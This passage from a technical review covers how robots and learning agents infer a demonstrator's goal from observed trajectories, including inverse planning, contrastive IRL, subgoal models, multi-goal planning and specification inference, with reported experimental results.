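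Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared these inferences with the judgements of eight people on ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that models mistakes as random actions. When an agent turned back to fetch a key for the blue gem, the standard method still rated the yellow one as more likely, because it modelled turning back as a random action.

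The accuracy results are more mixed. In the gem maze, the planning model ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the trajectory, compared with 44% for the standard method. After three quarters, the standard method was ahead in the maze, 80% to 74%, and in the other three test domains. However, this version of the standard method had a large advantage because it had access to the test trajectories while computing its policies. Without that access, it did no better than chance in the maze because the computation did not converge.

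The planning model also had an advantage, because the inefficient trajectories came from the same kind of planner it assumes. A better test used trajectories from five volunteers. The model identified the right goal in 79% of maze cases and 73% of cases in a task of stacking lettered blocks into words.

### When the demonstrator has habits

People also have habits, which a model of random or short-sighted behaviour does not capture. If someone on her way to B always walks right first and then up, two steps right are as likely for B as for A. If she always walks up first, the same two steps rule B out. Excess cost gives a probability of 0.50 in both cases.

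Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, learn such habits from examples. Their method trains a separate policy for each candidate goal, using earlier demonstrations by people or agents who had that goal. When a new demonstration arrives, it measures how far each policy's actions differ from the observed ones and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference. This requires no planning and no normaliser. (A policy that gives action probabilities would not need a normaliser either, because the probabilities of the available actions already add up to 1 at every step.)

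Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL in a grid with two goals, where the demonstrator had a preferred route to each goal although other routes were equally short. Given 20% to 40% of the path, GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. A method that used Q-learning to learn how to reach each goal scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a combined measure of precision and recall, which is no better than guessing.

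In another test, the demonstrator turned unnecessarily on the spot before every move. The table shows the same combined measure for two versions of GRAIL, one trained with behaviour cloning and one with GAIL.

| Candidate goals | Share of the path seen | Q-learning | GRAIL with cloning | GRAIL with GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
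| 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The advantage is clearest with six goals. When the demonstrators took the shortest path without extra turns, the Q-learning method was the most accurate with two or four goals, but the GAIL version was slightly more accurate with six.

These results show that a robot can learn habits from seven demonstrations per goal. But the same scripts produced the training and test paths, so the tests don't measure how well the robot would handle a new person with different habits. A household robot could collect examples from the people it lives with, although someone would have to label the goals. GRAIL also always picks one of its candidate goals, so it needs a check on how well the best one fits. An unusually large difference between the observed actions and those of the best-fitting policy could indicate a poor fit, as a high excess cost does.

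### When the demonstrator tries to be clear

A demonstrator who knows that the robot is watching can make the robot's task easier. If the person in the grid wants B, she can walk up first instead of right. She is still on a shortest path, and B's probability rises to 0.88 after one step. If the robot knows that she is trying to be clear, it can also learn from what she doesn't do. Two steps right are then evidence for A, because she would have walked up if she had wanted B.

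Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained an artificial teacher to make its goals clear in a simulated block-stacking task with 35 goals. The teacher received extra reward whenever Bayes' rule, applied to its movements, recovered the goal it was pursuing. Suppose a green and a red block are close together and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If it moves the blue block over to the other two, it could also be showing "blue next to red". Moving the green block away from the red one and over to the blue one is a clearer demonstration.

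In tests where one demonstration could satisfy two goals at once, the ordinary teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations in 64% of cases, compared with 9% for the teacher trained to be clear.

They also trained some learners to recognise the goals behind their own movements. The table shows how often each learner inferred the teacher's goal correctly.

| Teacher | Learner | With 100 demonstrations per goal | With 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
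|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 75% |
| Clear | Ordinary | 50% | 80% |
| Ordinary | Trained on its own goals | 61% | 76% |
| Clear | Trained on its own goals | 69% | 85% |

With few demonstrations, training the learner helped more than training the teacher, and training both worked best. The best pair still failed to communicate the goal in 15% of cases after 1,000 demonstrations per goal. Both teacher and learner were artificial, so the gains may differ with people.

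Clear demonstrations are not always efficient, which can conflict with the excess-cost check. Dragan and colleagues found that the most predictable movement towards a goal can differ from the one that best reveals it. A follow-up study, *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), exaggerated a robot's movements to make its goal clearer. This helped people recognise the goal up to a limit, beyond which they became confused and less confident. A robot that watches an exaggerated demonstration may find a high excess cost even when nothing is wrong. If the robot will learn from people who are deliberately teaching, it would be sensible to measure normal excess cost on demonstrations from such people.

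### Acting when the goal is uncertain

A robot that must act immediately can assume the most probable goal, which gives it the best chance of being right. In the grid example, that chance is only 50% after two steps, so waiting, hedging or asking is often better.

Waiting helps if the person is still moving. One more step right raises A from 0.50 to 0.88. In GRAIL's test with six goals and unnecessary turns, the cloning version scored 0.42 after 10% of the path, 0.63 after 20% and 0.84 after 30%. But in zero-shot imitation, the robot usually receives a finished recording, so waiting may not provide any more evidence.

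To hedge, the robot chooses actions that are useful for more than one goal. If it starts at (0,0), it can walk to (2,0) first, because this square is on a shortest path to both A and B. It should not aim for the average of the two goals, since (3, 1.5) is neither of them. At (2,0) it has to choose. If it can recognise a mistake on arrival and then go to the other goal, trying A first takes 2 steps plus a 50% chance of 5 more, or 4.5 on average. Trying B first takes 5.5 on average, so A is better even though the goals are equally probable. Trying one goal and then the other only works if the mistake is reversible, unlike, for example, pouring tea into the wrong cup.

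Asking the person is often the easiest way to identify the goal. In Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' training procedure, the teacher tells the learner whether it has inferred the right goal, and with two candidates, one such answer identifies the goal. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is as bad as 10 extra steps and a question as bad as 2, the robot should ask whenever the probability of a mistake is above 20%. It would then ask after the person's second step to the right but not after her third.

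By this rule, the robot would not ask a question after the detour either, because A has a probability of 0.98. The excess-cost check should therefore be a separate reason to ask, and the robot needs to ask about the route. If it asked whether A was the goal, the person would say yes, and the robot would still not know why she had avoided the direct route.

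## Training an agent to infer goals, and what the tests showed

The normaliser is rarely practical to compute for a robot arm, so contrastive IRL, the method of Wantlin and colleagues, avoids computing it. Before any demonstration, the agent sets itself goals in a simulator, tries to reach them, and trains a neural network to predict the goal from its own movements. When a person later gives a demonstration, the same network predicts the person's goal, and the agent pursues it with the policy it learned in the simulator.

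### Choosing goals to practise

The agent starts without demonstrations, rewards or a list of likely tasks. It first moves at random and stores the states it visits. Then it repeatedly chooses a goal, tries to reach it and updates its networks.

The rule for choosing goals is called GoalKDE, after kernel density estimation. It places a small bell curve on each stored state and adds the curves, so the total is high where the agent has often been and low where it has rarely been. The next goal is the stored state with the lowest total. If the tea robot has spent most of its time near the counter and has reached the window only once, it will practise going to the window until that is no longer unusual.

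The rule does not distinguish useful states from harmful ones. A broken cup on the floor is also a rare state, so if a robot practised this way in a real kitchen, the rule would favour breaking more cups. Practising in a simulator avoids the damage, but Wantlin and colleagues list the need for one as a limitation of the method.

Density estimates also become less useful as goals include more features. If we divide each feature into ten ranges, a goal with two coordinates has 100 combinations, while a goal with three coordinates of position and three of velocity has a million. Most combinations then have few visits or none, so rarity is little help in choosing what to practise next. *Unsupervised Contrastive Goal Reaching* avoids the density estimate by choosing goals with the agent's critic, the network that already estimates which states the agent can reach. This did better than strong earlier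 methods, particularly on complex goals with many features. Wantlin and colleagues regard GoalKDE as replaceable and did not attempt a full comparison of rules for choosing goals.

### Learning which actions lead to a goal

To reach a goal, the agent needs to know which actions make that state more likely later on. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a classification problem. They take a state s and action a from a stored trajectory, a state from later in the same trajectory, and a random state from the stored data. A *contrastive critic* learns to tell the later state from the random one. It condenses s and a into one vector, φ(s, a), and the candidate state g into another, ψ(g). Its score is their inner product:

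f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

The delay before the later state is random, and short delays are more common. With γ = 0.9, the delay averages ten steps. Contrastive IRL uses a harder version of the exercise, in which the critic has to pick the true later state from a batch of candidates. In one test, a batch had 1,024 examples.

With enough data, the score approaches

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g later | s, a) / P(g) ]

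Suppose the robot is in the middle of the room. After a step forward, 30% of the later states have the cup on the table, compared with 10% after a step back and 2% across all the data. The scores are log(30/2) = 2.7 and log(10/2) = 1.6, so the policy learns to step forward. Dividing by the 2% doesn't change this choice, because the 2% is the same for every action.

Eysenbach and colleagues proved that P(g later | s, a) equals the expected discounted reward for reaching g and staying there, so the agent can learn to pursue goals without computing a reward. But the stored data mix trajectories in which the agent was pursuing different goals. The critic therefore estimates where the agent's average behaviour leads, not where the agent would end up if it were aiming for g.

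Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee that training improves the policy applies to a version that discards some trajectories. It keeps a trajectory only if the agent would have been about as likely to produce it when aiming for the state it reached as when aiming for its original goal. If ε is the largest relative difference allowed between those probabilities and γ is the discount factor, one round of training can reduce the expected reward by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). In a room with a finite number of states, that reward lies between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. The proof also assumes a perfect critic. In practice, discarding trajectories sometimes hurt performance, and the main experiments left this step out. The experimental results are therefore stronger evidence for contrastive critics than the guarantee is.

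Wantlin and colleagues add a term for entropy, which measures how random the agent's actions are. In the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator values some randomness, so the agent must behave the same way for its practice to resemble her demonstrations. A separate network estimates how random the agent's future actions will be, and the policy is trained to maximise a weighted sum of this estimate and progress towards the goal. In the experiments, the weight on randomness was only 0.00001. The agent probably made few random moves once it had learned a task, so a network trained on its behaviour may not work well for people who wander or make mistakes.

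### Learning to guess the goal

The agent sets itself a goal in each practice run, and that goal serves as the label for training a network q(g | τ) to predict the goal from the trajectory. Training maximises the average of log q(g | τ), with g drawn from the prior and τ from the agent's policy for that goal. This average is highest when q equals the true posterior.

The example of the hall and kitchen with the stiff door shows why the network does not need to calculate the normaliser. Suppose the agent follows the maximum-entropy model and practises each goal 10,000 times, with three steps per run. It will try the door three times and get through on the third try in about 118 of the hall runs and about 154 of the kitchen runs. A network that learns these frequencies gives the kitchen a probability of 154/(118 + 154) = 0.57, the same as the formula with the normaliser gives. Few of the hall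 runs follow this pattern because staying in the hall is easy, so the agent usually collects its reward in other ways.

This works only if the network learns from the goals the agent was pursuing. The paper's pseudocode leaves some doubt about this, because the network is trained on state-action pairs with "goals from their future", which means states the agent reached later, whether or not it was aiming for them. Suppose the door opens once in a hundred tries and γ = 0.99. An agent that wanted to stay in the hall would have little reason to try the door, so a network trained on intended goals would treat a single try as strong evidence for the kitchen. But the agent still spends about half of the discounted time after a try in the hall, so a network trained on later states would give the hall and the kitchen about equal probability.

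### What the consistency result assumes

Wantlin and colleagues prove that their method is *consistent*, meaning it recovers the correct distribution over the demonstrator's goals. They start with the usual aim of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is to match the model's trajectories for each goal to the expert's as closely as possible. If the expert and the model have the same prior over goals, this aim splits into predicting which trajectories occur and recovering the goal from each one. The true posterior is too hard to compute, so they train the network to approximate it, using a measure of error they can estimate from the agent's own samples.

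The proof assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal in the goal space. It therefore takes the goal-as-summary hypothesis for granted and provides no evidence for it.

It also assumes that the agent practises each goal as often as people pursue it. This is unlikely, because GoalKDE favours rare states by design. Suppose the robot has practised reaching the sink four times as often as reaching the table, while the person goes to the table four times as often as to the sink. If a trajectory fits both goals equally well, the network gives the sink a probability of 0.8, although the correct probability is 0.2. A designer who knew both sets of frequencies could correct for the difference, but during practice the agent has no information about people's habits.

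Finally, the policy has to be optimal. If the robot has only learned a roundabout way to the far shelf, the network will associate that shelf with roundabout routes and may infer that a person who walks straight there is going somewhere else.

### Making one guess per step

A network that takes a whole trajectory as input is hard to train. Wantlin and colleagues instead let the network make a guess from each state and action, and multiply the guesses:

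q(g | τ) ∝ q(g | s₀, a₀) · q(g | s₁, a₁) · …

This is called a *mean-field* approximation. In principle it loses nothing, because the true posterior is also a product over steps. The total reward is a sum over steps, so its exponential is a product. For a trajectory of T steps, the prior and the normaliser also fit into that product if each step includes the factor (P(g)/Z_g)^(1/T).

In practice, each guess is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, and a product of Gaussians is another Gaussian. After two steps right in the earlier grid example, A and B are equally probable, and the Gaussian that best fits both has its peak halfway between them, where the person is not going. The curve can be wide to reflect uncertainty, but the agent still uses the peak as its goal. A network that gave separate probabilities to a list of goals would not have this problem.

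Another error can arise if the network learns each guess separately, as the pseudocode suggests. Each guess then includes the prior, so multiplying the guesses counts the prior once per step. If the table was the goal in 60% of practice runs and the sink in the rest, ten uninformative steps would still raise the table's probability to 0.98.

Despite these weaknesses, guessing step by step led to better imitation than using the whole trajectory in every environment tested, both for policies trained with contrastive reinforcement learning and for those trained by cloning. The step-by-step method also has fewer parameters and can guess the goal before the demonstration ends. But each demonstrator in these tests went to one goal and could stay there, so the complete trajectories probably rarely produced two separate peaks.

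### Tests with goal-seeking demonstrators

Wantlin and colleagues first tested the method on four kinds of simulated task.

| Task | What the demonstrator does | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Moves the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target | 20 million |
| Pusher | Pushes an object to a target with a robot arm | 60 million |
| Ant | Walks a four-legged robot to a point near its start | 30 million |
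| PointMaze | Moves a point through one of three mazes | 40 to 120 million |

For each environment, the researchers trained an expert with contrastive reinforcement learning on the kinds of goals it would have to demonstrate. They then sampled 2,000 goals and recorded the expert pursuing each one. The agent's *imitation score* is its total reward divided by the expert's average total reward, so a score of 1 means the agent did as well as the expert.

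Contrastive IRL scored higher than the forward-backward method and HILP, another method that trains an agent in advance for many tasks. It also beat a simple rule that finds the recorded state closest to the agent's current one and copies the expert's action there.

The forward-backward method normally learns from a large, varied set of exploratory data, but these tests did not provide one. One version had to collect its own data online, while another learned from 2,000 expert trajectories of 1,025 steps each, or about two million steps. The expert data gave the second version an advantage, but an expert heading for its goals visits few other states and rarely shows what happens after a bad action.

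Further tests suggest that much of contrastive IRL's advantage came from its policy and not from better goal inference. When both methods simply took the last state as the goal, the forward-backward method got only a small fraction of contrastive IRL's score. Giving it the goal that contrastive IRL had inferred improved its imitation, but not enough to match contrastive IRL. Wantlin and colleagues attribute the gap to the forward-backward method having a larger problem to solve, because it is trained to handle every reward function, whereas contrastive IRL only has to learn to reach goals.

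The agent scored significantly higher when the researchers gave it the true goal, so its goal inference still had room for improvement. In Pusher, wrongly inferred goals explained most of the gap between the agent and the expert. In Ant, most of the gap probably arose because the goals the agent had practised differed from those in the test.

The demonstrators could stay at their goals once they reached them, so taking the last state as the goal already worked well. The tests therefore give little evidence that the normaliser helps.

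Wantlin and colleagues compared GoalKDE with practice on goals drawn from the test distribution, which an agent would not normally have access to. In Reacher, GoalKDE led to nearly perfect imitation. In the mazes, it kept working as the layout grew, while practice on the test goals failed. This may be because an agent that starts with distant goals rarely reaches any of them, whereas GoalKDE moves outwards from places the agent has already visited.

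The results look more general than they are because the expert and the imitator learned with nearly the same algorithm, so they probably moved in similar ways, and because the network had been trained on movements much like those in the test. A person's goal would be harder to infer.

The appendix also lists only one random seed, which means one training run for each type of policy. Testing on 2,000 goals measures how well that agent handles different tasks, but not whether a second agent trained the same way would do as well. Scores can vary widely between such agents. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) trained HILP with eight seeds and found an average score of 393 on four simulated walker tasks, with a standard deviation of 108.

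### Demonstrators with ordinary rewards

The more relevant tests of whether one goal state can stand in for a reward function used experts with no goal state. Wantlin and colleagues trained experts to make the four-legged robot run forward, jump and flip, using a different learning algorithm and ordinary rewards from a standard benchmark. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the imitator earned than the expert. Agents with contrastive pretraining had lower regret on these tasks than the forward-backward method and HILP.

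The goal space needed more features because a horizontal position is not enough to describe a jump. One version of the goal included three coordinates of position and three of linear velocity. Another used the robot's angular velocity, or how fast it is turning. Each version required 600 million practice steps, twenty times as many as learning to walk to a point required.

With these features, a goal can nearly describe the original reward. For running, a forward speed is almost enough. A robot can't stay in the air when it jumps, so a policy that maximizes its time at a certain height has to keep returning to that height. It may therefore jump repeatedly even though its goal is a single state.

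These results are good evidence that a goal can stand in for some rewards that were not written as goals, but much weaker evidence that a robot could find such a goal for an unfamiliar task. Someone had to decide before practice whether the agent should learn about linear or angular velocity, which depends on knowing that the demonstrator might flip. Three tasks with one simulated body also support a narrower claim than the conclusion on Wantlin and colleagues' conference poster, which is that goals are an "efficient & expressive summary of behavior".

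The paper is more cautious in its limitations section, which says the method needs more research before it is used with people, in safety-critical settings or where data are scarce. It also suggests describing goals in language or combining several kinds of input, and using several sub-goals to summarise some behaviour.

### Results from rival methods in 2026

Much of the recent work on rival methods tries to improve the forward-backward method, in which the policies and the predictions of where they lead depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues, two of whom also worked on contrastive IRL, show that the standard proof of convergence does not apply to this circular dependence. In an environment with only three states, the method had not reached the correct solution after 100,000 training steps.

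They also prove that an exact solution would need at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of states and actions. In the room of 100 squares with five moves each, that minimum is 500. With fewer dimensions, the error can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions.

The alternative, *one-step forward-backward learning*, predicts only where the behaviour in the existing data would lead, then improves on that behaviour once. This removes the loop, and in the small example the method converged within 40,000 steps. However, the method can fall short on tasks that need several rounds of improvement. The abstract reports an average gain of 24% over the original method across ten groups of tasks, but the gains were uneven. The score for a four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, while the score for a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379.

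The gains were small or negative when the agent had to reach a goal and received the state directly instead of camera images.

| Goal-reaching task | Forward-backward | One-step version | HILP | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 | 13 |
| Handling several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 | 8 |

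Zheng and colleagues suspect that a goal reward gives the one-step version too little to learn from, because the reward is positive at only one state. HILP and ICVF, which explicitly learn a measure of distance to a goal, scored better. This is consistent with Wantlin and colleagues' explanation that an agent learns to reach goals more easily when its training concentrates on goals.

The way these methods identify the task may also have held them back. They describe a task by a short vector, and usually choose the one whose predicted rewards have the smallest average squared error. If one state in 10,000 has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, predicting 0 everywhere gives an average squared error of only 0.0001 but misses the goal completely. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) start from the usual vector and adjust it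 to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good and bad states. A penalty keeps the new predictions close to the old ones.

In a medium-sized maze, this adjustment raised the forward-backward method's success rate from 78% to 89% and HILP's from 74% to 88%, without any retraining of the agents. But in a large maze, it reduced the forward-backward method's success rate from 52% to 46%.

The two papers also report different scores for the original methods. On navigation in the large ant maze, the unadjusted forward-backward method scored 25 in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 52 in Tu and colleagues' tests, while HILP scored 34 and 49. Zheng and colleagues had noticed similar inconsistencies in earlier work and reimplemented all the methods. Because a baseline's score can double from one implementation to another, its poor performance against contrastive IRL is only moderate evidence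 against the method itself. Neither paper's main comparison includes contrastive IRL. Both comparisons give the agent the reward or goal directly, so they test how well it carries out a task but not how well it interprets a demonstration.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* starts from demonstrations and addresses changes that occur after training, such as a more slippery floor or a weaker motor. The effects of such changes build up over a trajectory. If each action's outcome probabilities shift by at most 1%, the distribution of states the expert visits can shift by up to 99% at γ = 0.99. The method chooses the policy that best matches the expert's actions under the worst of a range of possible changes. In three simulated environments, it was much more robust than ordinary forward-backward imitation, without using any data from the changed conditions. A goal inferred by contrastive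 IRL might still be correct after such a change, but the agent would pursue it with a policy learned under the original conditions.

Some behaviour cannot be summarised by a goal or by any other reward on states and actions. For example, a guard may check two doors in a random order so that nobody can predict her rounds, but under an ordinary reward, always choosing the better door is at least as good as choosing at random. In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) add an entropy term to the forward-backward method so that it also learns random policies. The agent can then search these policies for one that explores widely or matches a demonstrator's overall pattern of visits. They prove that, with ideal training, the learned policies include one arbitrarily close to the best for any smooth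 objective of this kind, but they do not prove that the search will find it.

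## When the demonstration has several steps

Suppose the person in the grid walks from (0,0) to A at (4,0) and then straight back, perhaps to check that a window is shut. The round trip takes 8 steps. Because she ends where she began, the cheapest way on to any goal costs as much as the cheapest way there from the start. For every goal g, the excess cost is therefore

8 + C\*(s → g) − C\*(s → g) = 8

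If every goal has the same score, the posterior equals the prior, so A and B are as probable as they were before she moved, even though she visited A and never visited B. The last-state rule gives (0,0) as the goal, so a robot that starts there will stay there. The excess-cost check at least shows that something is wrong, since no destination can explain a detour of 8 steps.

The result changes if, as Baker and colleagues assume, steps have a cost only until the person reaches her goal. If her goal is A, the four steps there are efficient and the four steps back add no cost, so the excess cost is 0 for A and still 8 for B. With equal priors, A's probability is 0.9997. It falls to about 0.92 if the model also treats the walk back as four random moves, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of retracing her path.

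A model in which the demonstration ends on arrival at the goal gives the opposite answer. She didn't stop at A, so A is impossible and B gets all the probability. Even a robot that correctly infers A will go there and stay, without coming back.

### Steps that fit into one goal

Many tasks with several steps still have a single goal state. If the person opens the door and then switches off the light, "door open, light off" describes the result, and the order makes no difference. Making tea takes more steps, and their order matters, but "hot tea in the cup" may still be enough because physical constraints determine the order. The water, for example, has to be heated before it can be poured hot. A robot that can already reach this goal will find the steps on its own.

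One goal state is not enough if a good and a bad way of doing the task can end in the same state. The state then has to include a record of what happened earlier.

| Intention | Why the final state is not enough | What the state would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A before B | Someone who skips A also ends at B | Whether she had been to A when she reached B |
| Go to A and come back | She ends where she started | Whether she has been to A |
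| Toss a ball two metres high and catch it | The ball ends in her hand | The greatest height so far |
| Patrol between A and B | The task has no final state | Whether she has been to B since her last visit to A |

The goal for the patrol could be "at A, having just been to B", with a record of the visit to B that resets one step after she arrives at A. A robot that maximises its time at this goal has to keep walking back and forth. But as with the rug, the designer has to think of the record before training.

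### What people infer from a path

People who watch someone else move often infer more than a destination. In their maze experiments, Baker and colleagues told people that the moving figures were aliens, and compared people's judgements with four models:

- **Single goal:** the alien heads for one place throughout, and any detour is random.
- **Changing goal:** after each step, the alien may switch to a different goal.
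- **Subgoal:** the alien may want to pass through a particular square on its way to the final goal.
- **Last move:** the goal is whatever the alien most recently moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched unfinished paths and judged which of three marked goals the alien was heading for. In the second, another 16 saw more of each path and judged which goal the alien had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths to one goal, then predicted whether the alien would take a direct or indirect route from a new starting point. The table shows each model's correlation with people's judgements.

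| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-goal model had the lowest correlation in all three experiments, although in the second it was not significantly worse than the subgoal model. Both models produce the same output for every point on a path, but people's answers changed along the way.

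The last-move rule did well because the latest step usually points to the goal. It failed when the earlier path mattered. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B, but the alien walked round the wall. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest steps fitted both equally well. If the alien later turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds. The changing-goal model reproduced both judgements.

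That flexibility makes the changing-goal model worse at predicting a new route. It treats a detour as a change of mind, so it predicts more arbitrary changes in future, whereas the subgoal model predicts that the alien will visit the same square again. People were more confident in a subgoal when the detour was larger and when more paths from different starting points passed through the same square. They did not infer a subgoal when a wall explained the detour.

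In each experiment, the model that best predicted people's judgements also gave the highest probability to the paths. An observer could therefore use the paths to learn which kind of goal to look for. However, Baker and colleagues calculated these probabilities from all the paths in an experiment, and a robot with one trajectory has much less evidence. The experiments also measured what people infer, not whether they are right about a real person's intentions.

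### Dividing the path into subgoals

A subgoal model can explain the round trip, but it needs a prior against subgoals because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a long enough list of subgoals can fit any path exactly.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the person has no subgoal and 0.1 that she has one. It divides the 0.1 evenly among 100 squares and assumes her final goal is the square where she finished. The excess cost is now the number of steps she took beyond the shortest route through the subgoal.

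| Subgoal | Prior | Excess cost | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 8 | 0.21 |
| A, at (4,0) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.69 |
| (3,0) | 0.001 | 2 | 0.09 |
| (2,0) | 0.001 | 4 | 0.01 |

A is the most probable subgoal despite its low prior, because otherwise she wasted all 8 steps. If she had turned back after only two squares, "no subgoal" would have a probability of 0.93. This fits the finding that people see a larger detour as better evidence of a subgoal.

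The search grows quickly with the number of steps. With 100 squares, there are a million possible sequences of three subgoals, and the robot usually does not know how many to look for. Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Modeling human understanding of complex intentional action*, use a Bayesian nonparametric model, which does not need this number fixed in advance. Michini and How applied similar statistics to inverse reinforcement learning in 2012. Their method divides the demonstrated steps into groups and explains each group by a simple reward for reaching one subgoal.

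### Following every demonstrated state

The robot can treat each recorded state in turn as its next goal, so it doesn't have to choose subgoals. Pathak and colleagues did this with images. Their robot used a separate network, the *goal recogniser*, to compare its current view with the goal image and determine when to move on to the next one. They trained this network on the robot's own exploration, using views only a few actions away from a goal as positive examples and more distant views as negative ones.

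In one test, a wheeled robot in an office received every fifth image from a demonstrated route. On a maze-like route, it reached 100%, 60% and 100% of the images in three runs. On a complete loop, it reached none in one run and all in the other two. A loop ends where it starts, so the last image alone would have given the robot little information about the task.

The intermediate images also help the robot reach goals it can't yet reach from a single image. Given one image of a goal in the same room, it succeeded in six of eight runs, but it couldn't find a goal in another room. It had explored at random and had almost never moved between rooms. A series of images can therefore help even if the person cared only about the destination.

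However, the robot also copies steps that did not matter. In the tea example, it would finish by walking to the window. If it started on the other side of the room, it would first go to where the demonstration began. The images also have to look roughly as they did in the demonstration, and three further attempts at the loop under very different lighting all failed.

### When one goal gets in the way of the next

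A robot that pursues one goal at a time can fail even if it is perfect at reaching each one. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* gives the example of a robot arm that must move an object through two positions. Throwing the object may be the fastest way to get it to the first position, but the arm may then be unable to reach the object to move it to the second.

The paper proves that this can happen even with an optimal policy. In its example, a state has two coordinates and a goal specifies only one of them. The agent has to reach position 1 and then position 2. One action always reaches position 1 in a single step, but leaves the agent in a state from which it can never reach position 2. Another action reaches position 1 in a state from which the agent can continue, but it sometimes fails and has to be repeated. If it works half the time, it takes two steps on average.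 The optimal policy for reaching position 1 quickly therefore chooses the certain action, and the agent gets stuck.

The problem disappears if every goal specifies the whole state, because only one state then satisfies each goal. But such goals are usually too specific.

The paper's own method, ZILOT, plans for several goals together. It uses a learned model of the environment to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. It then pairs the robot's past and predicted states with the demonstrated goals to minimize the total distance between them. This is an *optimal transport* problem, where distance is the estimated number of steps from a state to a goal. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence it finds, then plans again. Throwing the object now scores badly because the model predicts that the robot would end up far from the later goals.

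The table shows the share of goals that each method reached in the right order. Both next-goal methods use a recogniser to decide when to move on.

| Simulated task | Next goal, learned policy | Next goal, planning | ZILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding a cube | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Picking up and placing a cube | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Running, hopping and flipping | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
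| Following a route through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The gain is largest in the sliding task, which the researchers designed so that a careless move can lose the cube for good, because the table is slippery and extends beyond the arm's reach. In the maze, where a robot can easily correct its course, planning for several goals did not help on this measure.

ZILOT depends on the accuracy of its learned model, and it can still fail to account for anything beyond its planning horizon. The pairing also doesn't enforce the order of the goals, which enters mainly through the robot's estimates of when each goal is due. Those estimates determine how many goals the robot includes in the plan. If the plan covers the whole demonstration, visiting A and then B can score the same as visiting B and then A.

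Another solution is to also give the policy the goal after next. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, trained agents that receive two goals and earn a reward for each one they reach. This gives the agent a reason to reach the first goal in a state that suits the second. For example, a robot whose second goal is to pour can pick up a jug by its handle instead of its rim.

In one test, an agent steered a constant-speed car through a hallway with turnings on both sides, and the car got stuck if it hit a wall. The agent succeeded in 20% of trials when it knew only its next goal and in 100% when it knew two. With a simulated humanoid, the success rates were 0% with one goal and 46% with two, because an agent that knew only one goal often reached it off balance.

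In another maze, both agents nearly always succeeded, but the agent with one goal arrived too fast to turn and bounced off the walls. It took 510 steps on average, compared with 335 for the agent with two goals. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent had learned to stay at its goals, so the one-goal version slowed down before each one. Contrastive IRL also trains its policy to stay at goals, so it may well have the same problem with a series of subgoals.

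Replacing the second goal with a more distant one did not help. When Serris and colleagues used the third or fourth goal instead, the humanoid's success rate fell to 18%, and with the final goal it was 0%. They suggest that the agents failed to learn how their current actions affect distant goals. Even two goals can slow learning. In the pole-balancing task, the agent with two goals needed about 53,000 practice steps to succeed reliably, compared with 24,000 for the agent with one.

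An expert planner gave these agents well-chosen intermediate goals, but an imitator has to find such goals in the demonstration. Serris and colleagues describe an earlier method by Chenu and colleagues that starts from a single demonstration. It divides the demonstration into goals and trains an agent to reach them in order, but zero-shot imitation does not allow this extra training.

### Inferring a rule about the whole trajectory

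A list of subgoals can describe "A, then B, then home", but it cannot express that A and B may come in either order as long as both come before home. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) infer *specifications*, rules that a whole trajectory either satisfies or violates, which can express this. Their method uses the maximum-entropy model to calculate how probable the demonstrations are under each candidate specification, then searches a large set of candidates for the most probable one.

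Suppose the person making the round trip takes exactly eight steps, always satisfies the specification, and otherwise moves at random. On an open grid, 4,900 eight-step paths end where they began, so her path has a probability of 1 in 4,900 under the specification "end at the start". Only one of these paths also visits A, so her path is certain under "visit A and end at the start". Her path is therefore strong evidence for the second specification.

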